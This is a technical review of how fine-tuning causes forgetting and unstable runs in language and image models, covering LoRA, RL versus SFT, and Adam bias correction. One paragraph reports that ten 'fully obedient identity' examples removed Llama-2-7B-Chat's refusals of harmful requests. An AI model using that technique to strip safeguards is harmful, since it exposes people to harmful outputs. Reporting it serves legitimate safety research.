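Fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs while making it better on inputs like its training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed this with image classifiers. They trained on one kind of picture, such as sketches, and tested on others, such as photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. For comparison, they froze the pretrained representations and trained only the output layer.

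| Weights trained | Accuracy on images like the training set | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The right-hand column averages ten test sets. The sketches account for about a third of the seven-point gap between the first two rows. They are an unusual case because fine-tuning all the weights was also worse on new sketches.

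### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call feature distortion, which starts with the new output layer. This layer begins with random values, so the model's early errors are large, and the resulting updates change the representations of inputs that resemble the training data. The output layer then learns to fit the changed representations. Representations of unfamiliar inputs change less, so the output layer fits them poorly.

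They analysed it in a two-layer linear model, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ is the pretrained layer and $v$ the output layer. For a training example $x$ with correct answer $y$ and squared error, the gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v x^\top.$$

Each update to $B$ is built from training inputs, so an input perpendicular to all of them keeps its old representation. However, $v$ is applied to every input, and it still changes.

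Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the pretrained layer is $B = (1, 1)$, and the correct answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained layer then needs no change, because an output weight of $v = 2$ gives the correct answer for every input. The only training example is $(1, 0)$, with the answer 2.

- If only $v$ trains, it reaches 2. The model then also gives the right answer for (0, 1), which is 2.
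- If both layers train in tiny steps from $v = 0$, $v$ rises to 1.25 and the first entry of $B$ rises from 1 to 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training example is correct. But the second entry of $B$ is still 1, so the model answers 1.25 for (0, 1).
- If $v$ trains first and then both layers do, the error is already zero when the second stage begins. $B$ never moves, and both answers are right.

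The answer for (0, 1) never rises above 1.25 during the joint training, so stopping early would not help. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that, with good enough pretrained features and a poor starting output layer, fine-tuning has some error outside the span of the training data at every step. In their experiments, choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the unfamiliar test images raised fine-tuning's accuracy on those images to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

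The argument holds only when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs differ greatly from the training inputs. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning all the weights scored higher on unfamiliar animal pictures, at 71% against 66%. It also scored higher, at 92.3% against 82.7%, on a test set built to imitate the training set.

Direct measurements support the theory only modestly. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, about 11% less. Real photographs of different bears have a lot in common, so they are far from perpendicular. Training the output layer before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

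All of these experiments used image models. The standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT also adds a randomly initialized output layer, so the same mechanism could occur there. It should matter less in SFT, because a generative model keeps its pretrained output layer.

### Representational collapse

A model can also lose information that its new task doesn't need. For example, a film-review classifier doesn't need information about whether one sentence implies another. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "representational collapse" for when fine-tuning degrades representations that would have generalised to other tasks.

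They tested for collapse with linear probes instead of distances, because vectors can move without losing information. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the SST-2 film reviews and then trained a probe on its representations for each of six other GLUE tasks. On all six, the probes did worse after standard fine-tuning than after the alternatives they tried. Next they fine-tuned one model on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, and trained a new SST-2 probe after each stage. The SST-2 scores fell over the sequence under standard fine-tuning and stayed much steadier under their own method.

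The first test compares fine-tuning methods with one another, so it doesn't show how much the model lost relative to its pretrained state. Merchant and colleagues also found that most grammatical information survives fine-tuning, so the loss is selective.

Their remedy, R3F, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{R3F}} = L + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+z)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's predicted probabilities, and $z$ is small random noise added to the input's token vectors. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the subscript $S$ means the penalty adds the divergences in both directions. The penalty is large if tiny noise changes the prediction, so training favours predictions that vary smoothly. A variant called R4F also limits how strongly the output layer can amplify changes in the representation. R3F needs about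 a third more computation than standard fine-tuning. The adversarial methods it replaces search for the most damaging noise, and they need at least twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning.

On MRPC, R3F raised the median accuracy of RoBERTa-large over ten seeds from 84.4% to 91.2%. But training for longer and correcting a flaw in the Adam settings had already raised the median to 89.1%. R3F's penalty also doesn't involve the pretrained model, so it isn't obvious why R3F should preserve old information. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes R3F simply as a bias towards locally smooth predictions.

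### Is the knowledge erased or only hidden?

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A low score on an old task can mean that the information is gone, or that the model still holds it but no longer uses it.

To tell these apart, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

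The researchers next retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts about the second half, this retraining could not have restored them, because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Accuracy returned to almost 100% after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% at the end. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". Freezing the bottom layers reduced the forgetting, raising accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

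They report a similar result for safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its score for refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then restored the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, since ten refusals might simply teach a model to refuse.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where some recall of old facts returned without any retraining on them. They pretrained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

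They explain this with a small model of memory. Each fact links a subject to an answer, and all subjects share a common component of strength $\alpha$. While the model learns the new facts, the hidden vector $h_a$ of an old fact moves approximately as

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient over the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old vectors shift together. If the new answers all come from the part of the vocabulary that B uses, the shift favours that part, and the answers to A lose out. Yet even at the lowest point, most facts in A still ranked their correct answer first among the answers A uses.

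The recovery depends on normalisation, which fixes the length of each vector. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the components that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it and A's answers reappear. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When the new answers came from both parts of the vocabulary, the common shift largely cancelled out and only the slow loss remained.

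In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts. But recall of those facts recovered during training only when the answers could not be predicted from the new subjects, a condition that real fine-tuning data may often not meet.

### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA limits how much the weights can change, so it might preserve more than full fine-tuning does. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, either with instructions and answers or by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens. They measured forgetting by averaging the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, except where marked. The new-task scores are the best each method reached, so they may come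 from a different point in training than the general scores.

| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

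LoRA had a large advantage over full fine-tuning for code but almost none for mathematics, where full fine-tuning better balanced learning and forgetting. On the code instructions, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, did little to reduce forgetting in that setting.

Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their pattern when it chooses learning rates the same way, but finds that the pattern disappears when the learning rate can vary. In its experiments, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

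Other comparisons point in different directions:

- Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less even when it fitted the new task equally well. At large learning rates, which produced many intruder dimensions, it forgot more.
- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) matched the two methods on how much Qwen2.5-1.5B learned. On medical questions, full fine-tuning learned 191 new answers and forgot 264 old ones, and LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286.
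- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clinical guidelines cost an average of 1.9 or 4.7 points on unrelated tests, depending on the amount of training data. LoRA both learned less and forgot more, losing 11.1 and 14.1 points on a test of following instructions.
- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%.

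The BERT result shows that a forgetting score is hard to interpret alone, because a model that never learned a task well has less to forget. LoRA does seem a good choice among methods that train only a small number of weights. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that it had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

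In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT on example answers and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

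They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from the original model's answers. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. It needs no data from the old tasks.

A question with two acceptable answers shows why the methods might differ. Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.6, answer B with 0.2, and a wrong answer with 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so it can reach 99% accuracy while keeping A three times as likely as B, for a divergence of 0.43. If the SFT examples always use B, the model might reach the same accuracy by giving B 98% of the time and A 1%, for a divergence of 2.74.

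Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible predictors of forgetting in a small image network. They trained it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, accepting any digit of the correct parity as an answer, and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each predictor explained.

| Measure of change | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
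|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Representations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

For the language models, KL divergence explained 0.71 of the variation in forgetting. The small network's data included checkpoints from within the same runs, where divergence and forgetting might both grow simply because training continues. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which SFT on the labels that minimised the divergence forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In a separate test, SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

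They also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding another model's wrong answers to SFT had little effect. They conclude that the difference comes from on-policy training, which uses text that the current model has just generated.

Later results support this only partly. *GFT* (2026) also found that SFT produced the largest divergence and the most forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning again preserved more, but divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two models whose outputs drifted almost equally, by 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. That study was small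 and used a different measure of drift, so it doesn't test the KL claim directly.

Forgetting may also depend on the source of the SFT examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from Qwen3-32B and found much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. It attributes the difference to the closer match between the two Qwen models. However, the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so it may also have had more abilities to forget.

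### How much depends on the learning rate?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the most direct challenge to the on-policy explanation. They reran published comparisons in which SFT had caused severe forgetting, this time with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, these changes lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points and reduced forgetting on the old tasks by 9.27 points. In another comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B, retuned SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

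They then compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that is given the example answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old tasks.

| New task | Gain, SFT | Gain, self-distillation | Loss on old tasks, SFT | Loss on old tasks, self-distillation |
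|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks but clearly worse on the bar exam. With losses on old tasks limited to 3 points, it gained only 7.3 points on the exam, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. On-policy training therefore still has an advantage, but it is much smaller and less general than it appeared in the earlier comparisons. SFT looks worse when its settings are chosen only for the new task. On chemistry, it would have gained another 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 on old tasks.

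*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for distillation, in which one model learns from another's probabilities. Performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The learning rate mattered much more than whether the model trained on its own text. At equal learning rates, training on its own text usually led to slightly more forgetting.

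These findings weaken the claim that SFT causes forgetting because it trains on answers the model didn't generate. They don't refute the link between KL divergence and forgetting, since a low learning rate may work by keeping the divergence small. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate, but for SFT on language models they went no lower than 0.00001. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs of forgetting during training and found none in the size of the weight change or the training loss. The result for weight change agrees with *RL's Razor*, where weight distances predicted forgetting poorly.

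Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose abilities within the subject it is trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B-Base's success rate on a single attempt from 23.7% to 34.4%, but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 77.3% to 68.8%. Benchmarks that allow only one attempt would not show this loss.

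The measured damage from SFT also depends on the type of test. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage appeared when the model had to write code, solve mathematics problems, follow instructions or respond to harmful requests, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. Some of the missing ability may therefore be hidden rather than erased, but the researchers did not test the same knowledge in both formats.

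## Why do some fine-tuning runs on small datasets fail to learn?

Some fine-tuning runs fail because the early updates are too large and training ends before the model can recover. For BERT-large, correcting the optimiser and training for longer prevented most failures without adding any data, although researchers had at first blamed small datasets or the loss of pretrained knowledge. Some other models still fail even with both changes.

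Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, showed how bad the problem was by fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times across four datasets, changing only the random seeds between runs on the same dataset. One seed set the starting values of the new output layer, and another set the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on the three small datasets, and 15 of each kind on the larger SST-2. Every run used three epochs, batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

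| Dataset | Training examples | Standard deviation across runs | Best run | Best earlier score for BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.28 | 95.1 | 93.2 |

On RTE and MRPC, the scores fell into two groups. Some runs learned the task, while others ended near the score for always guessing the most common label. A run that does no better than this baseline is called a failed run. When scores split this way, the mean can be far from every run's score. For example, if half the runs score 53% and half score 70%, the mean is 61.5% and the standard deviation is 8.5 points.

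The two kinds of seed had similarly small effects on their own. Holding the output layer's starting values fixed reduced the standard deviation on RTE from 6.9 to 6.6, and holding the data order fixed reduced it to 6.7. Most of the variation must therefore come from particular combinations of the two, or from other randomness such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. However, a few sets of starting values did well on every task. One was the best of the 25 on both RTE and CoLA, and the second best on MRPC.

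The best runs' scores on RTE overstate how well the models perform, because the validation set has only 277 examples and picking the best of 625 runs partly selects for luck. Failed runs are easy to spot early. On CoLA, Dodge and colleagues could identify them halfway through the first epoch. With enough computing power for 20 full runs on MRPC, their best strategy was to start 41 runs and, after 30% of training, continue only the 11 most promising.

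### Inside a failed run

A failed run does not even fit its training examples. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) found that the training loss in failed RTE runs stayed close to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ throughout, which is the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of 50%. An overfitted model, by contrast, has a low training loss.

In failed runs, the gradients in the bottom layers also vanished. In a successful run, they were small for about the first 70 steps and then grew, ending nearly 100 times as large as in a failed run. Adam normally compensates for small gradients by dividing each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, but it adds a small constant to the divisor, which was 0.000001 in these runs. If a weight's gradient is typically 0.0000001, the constant cuts its update to about 9% of the normal size. This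 may be why the bottom layers stopped changing.

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the training loss on a plane through the pretrained, failed and successful weights. The failed run had ended in a valley with a high loss, and a ridge separated it from the successful run. The pattern was the same on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. But the plane covers only two of the model's 340 million dimensions, so there may be a way around the ridge outside the plane.

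*Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (Bui and Wang, 2026) suggests a reason for the vanishing gradients. It compares a failed and a successful run of RoBERTa-large on COPA, a small reasoning dataset. In the failed run, the special token that feeds the classifier had nearly the same vector for every example.

A model in this state gets almost no useful training signal. Suppose every example has the same representation and the two labels are equally common. The output layer can then do no better than give each label a probability of 50%. Examples with different labels push the representation in opposite directions with equal strength, so the average push is zero, even though every example still has a loss of 0.693.

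Bui and Wang measured this conflict by comparing the gradients of correctly and incorrectly classified examples. In the failed run, these pointed in opposing directions at 90% of steps. But this could be a symptom of the failure, because when a model gives every example the same label, the examples it gets right all have one true label and those it gets wrong have the other, so their gradients would naturally conflict.

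Their intervention is better evidence. They scaled down the gradients from examples the model already classified correctly, which weakened one side of the conflict. Over ten seeds on RTE, this raised mean accuracy from 76.2% to 83.6% and reduced the standard deviation from 15.4 points to 1.6.

### Does forgetting cause the failures?

One early theory was that models in failed runs had lost too much of their pretrained knowledge. To test it, Mosbach and colleagues measured how well models from three failed and three successful RTE runs could still fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text. Then, using the same test as Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, they replaced the fine-tuned layers with the pretrained ones, starting from the top.

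The models from failed runs had become much worse at filling in missing words. Restoring about the top 10 of their 24 layers to the pretrained weights was often enough to recover this ability, so the damage was in the top layers. The models from successful runs were damaged in the same layers, but much less.

The failed models had forgotten the pretraining task without learning the new one. Their gradients stayed large only near the output, so training kept changing the top layers while most of the others barely changed. Mosbach and colleagues therefore conclude that the optimisation failure causes the forgetting, rather than the reverse.

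### Too little data or too few steps?

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether runs on small datasets fail because they have fewer examples or because they take fewer steps. They cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each and fine-tuned with 25 seeds. When they trained for three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA.

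They repeated the experiment on SciTail, a set of school science questions where always guessing the most common label is right 63% of the time. The step counts below are calculated from the batch size of 16.

| Training examples | Epochs | Steps | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23,600 | 3 | About 4,400 | 95.1% | 0.4 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | About 190 | 69.8% | 17.9 | 89.4% |
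| 1,000 | 71 | About 4,500 | 87.5% | 0.9 | 89.1% |

The extra steps fixed the bad runs but did not improve the best ones. Even the long runs still scored about 8 points below runs on the full dataset, because they had less data.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. BERT's recipe raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of training, a phase called warm-up, and then lowers it to zero. Training for 71 epochs therefore lengthened the warm-up from about 19 steps to about 450, and the slower rise in learning rate could have prevented some of the failures.

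### The missing correction in Adam

The early steps were also larger than intended because BERT's original code left out part of Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Adam moves each weight in proportion to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $m_t$ and $v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) illustrates this with a gradient that always equals $b$, which gives $m_t = (1-\beta_1^t)\,b$ and $v_t = (1-\beta_2^t)\,b^2$. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m_t$ is nearly right after a few dozen steps, but $v_t$ takes about 1,000. Until then, dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the steps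 too large.

Standard Adam fixes this with bias correction, which multiplies the learning rate by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

Without bias correction, each step is too large by the inverse of this factor. At step 10, for example, the factor is 0.0998/0.651 = 0.153, so the step is 6.5 times too large. The table shows this for three epochs on RTE with batches of 32, which take 234 steps. The last column includes the learning rate's warm-up and later decline.

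| Step | Uncorrected step, relative to corrected step | Scheduled learning rate, share of maximum | Effective learning rate, relative to scheduled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 43% | 2.8 |
| 23 (warm-up ends) | 6.0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 64% | 2.1 |
| 234 | 2.2 | 0% | 0 |

A nominal learning rate of 0.00002 therefore acts like 0.00012 at the end of the warm-up, well above the recommended maximum of 0.00005.

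Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, tested the correction with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. With it, the scores varied much less and the training loss fell faster. On the full MNLI dataset, test accuracy was nearly the same with the correction (86.9%) and without it (87.0%). Training on MNLI takes so many steps that the averages are accurate for almost all of it.

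Mosbach and colleagues found that the correction helped BERT and ALBERT more than RoBERTa, probably because RoBERTa's recipe sets $\beta_2$ to 0.98, which makes its second average settle much sooner. By the same formula, leaving out the correction makes RoBERTa's steps at most about 1.6 times too large.

Bias correction is only one way to keep the early steps small. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, describe it as a hidden learning-rate schedule. When they pretrained a language model with 160 million weights using a warm-up and a tuned learning rate, they got equally good results with and without the correction. At a constant learning rate with the usual $\beta$ values, removing the correction made the results worse. Mosbach and colleagues found that training for longer at a lower learning rate made fine-tuning much more stable.

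### Longer training

Mosbach and colleagues combined bias correction with 20 epochs of training, keeping the maximum learning rate at 0.00002. They compared this with the standard recipe and with Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. The table gives the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | RTE accuracy | MRPC F1 | CoLA correlation |
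|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, three epochs | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
| Bias correction and 20 epochs | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The standard recipe's standard deviation on RTE is low mainly because most of its runs failed. Their mean score was 50.9%, below the 53% baseline. The new recipe raised the average much more than the best score. Its best RTE run reached 71.1%, compared with 67.5% for the standard recipe and 74.4% for Mixout.

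Longer training and bias correction partly solve the same problem, because a longer schedule reaches its full learning rate later, when Adam's averages are more accurate. In these runs, which used batches of 16, the warm-up lasts about 47 steps with three epochs and 312 with 20. Without bias correction, the steps at the end of the warm-up would be 4.6 times too large with three epochs but only 1.9 times too large with 20.

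The long training did not lower accuracy on the development set, even when the training loss fell to 0.00001, so the failures on RTE were not due to overfitting. Fine-tuning on small datasets can still overfit in other ways.

### Replacing the top layers with random ones

Zhang and colleagues found that BERT's pretrained top layers can be a poor starting point. They gave new random weights to the top one to six layers and to the pooler, a small layer between the special token's vector and the classifier. Pasad and colleagues' speech experiment had a similar result. The table shows mean test scores over 20 seeds, with bias correction. The last row uses only 1,000 of MNLI's training examples.

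| Dataset | Pretrained top layers, 3 epochs | Pretrained top layers, longer | Random top layers, 3 epochs | Random top layers, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| MRPC | 90.8 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| CoLA | 63.0 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| MNLI (1,000 examples) | 52.2 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Random top layers helped most clearly on the reduced MNLI dataset, where three epochs are only 96 steps. Longer training gave most of the same benefit, so random top layers may mainly help the model learn faster. The gains on RTE are less certain because its test set had only 139 examples, and a 3-point gain is about four more correct answers.

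The random top layers also moved less during fine-tuning than the pretrained ones had, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had less to unlearn. But they measured each layer's L2 distance from its own starting point. A random layer that barely moves is still far from its pretrained weights, so the shorter distance does not mean the model kept more of its pretraining. Replacing too many layers had a drawback, since with ten random layers the bottom layers could move further than usual.

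### Do Mixout and weight decay still help?

Some earlier remedies helped much less once the optimiser was corrected. In 2020, Lee, Cho and Kang proposed Mixout to prevent forgetting. They also found that it helped to pull the weights back towards their pretrained values at every step. This is a variant of weight decay, which ordinarily pulls weights towards zero.

When Zhang and colleagues added bias correction, fine-tuning on a larger dataset first was the only earlier remedy that still improved the average on all four small datasets. On MRPC, standard fine-tuning and both kinds of weight decay scored 90.8, while Mixout scored 90.4. On RTE, pulling the weights towards their pretrained values gave 69.6%, compared with 69.5% without it.

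Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods had been compensating for the missing correction. This makes sense for Mixout, because resetting weights to their pretrained values partly undoes steps that are too large.

### Failures that remain

Some models still fail with the corrected recipe. Zhang and colleagues used bias correction to fine-tune RoBERTa-large on RTE for 2,036 steps, or about 13 epochs. The mean score was 78.2%, but the standard deviation was 12.1 points. Starting the top layers from random weights raised the mean to 83.5% and cut the standard deviation to 1.4 points. The same change did not help ELECTRA on CoLA, where the standard deviation was 20.4 points without it and 20.1 with it.

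Recent work has found similar failures. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, the mean accuracy was 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Two failed runs at about 47% and three successful ones at about 84.5% would give those figures.

Runs that succeed can also differ in accuracy, and nobody has fully explained why. Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 BERT models fine-tuned on RTE and found that models with almost the same training loss could have noticeably different development-set accuracy. Better optimisation alone cannot remove these differences, because the runs already fit the training data almost equally well.

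Some of this variation comes from small test sets. If two models are equally good overall but exactly one is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ test questions, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/2n}$. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, pairs of models disagreed on 5.2% of BoolQ's roughly 3,270 yes-or-no test questions. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.28 points, close to the observed 0.24, so those models may have been equally good.

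Chance is a less convincing explanation for RTE. The improved BERT recipe had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs on 278 questions. For chance alone to produce that spread, pairs of models would have to disagree on about 41% of the questions. That is close to the 44% expected if models with 67% accuracy made completely unrelated errors. Models trained on the same examples probably make many of the same mistakes, so some of those runs probably produced better models than others.

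### Seed variance in larger models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely fine-tune large models with several seeds because doing so is expensive. The few studies that use several seeds suggest that the seed can still matter, although most do not report complete failures.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their random seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured from single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions.

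The low-scoring run learned to reason in Greek as consistently as the other two, so it was not a failed run in the sense used for BERT. However, it left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Too few training steps are unlikely to be the cause, because the training set was large, with about 59,000 examples.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that reliably detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two training methods would take about

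$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a 3.2-point difference would require about 40 runs per method. But three runs are too few to measure $\sigma$ well, and its 95% confidence interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Even small differences between seeds can be mistaken for an effect of training set size. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model whose error score seemed to fall from 0.049 to 0.035 as its training set grew to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds, the average score was about 0.040 at every size.

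Wrong labels may make complete failures more likely. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 after changing 40% of the labels in a classification dataset. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed entirely. Seeds can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-weight Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

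The pretraining task may also affect the stability of fine-tuning. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders of the same size pretrained on the same text. Encoders trained to predict the next token were less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate than those trained to fill in hidden words. The measure combined variation across seeds and learning rates, so it does not show how much of the variation came from the seeds.

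Much published research still does not examine this variation closely. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviewed 415 papers and found that 254 acknowledged the effects of randomness without investigating them further. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which comparisons using one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

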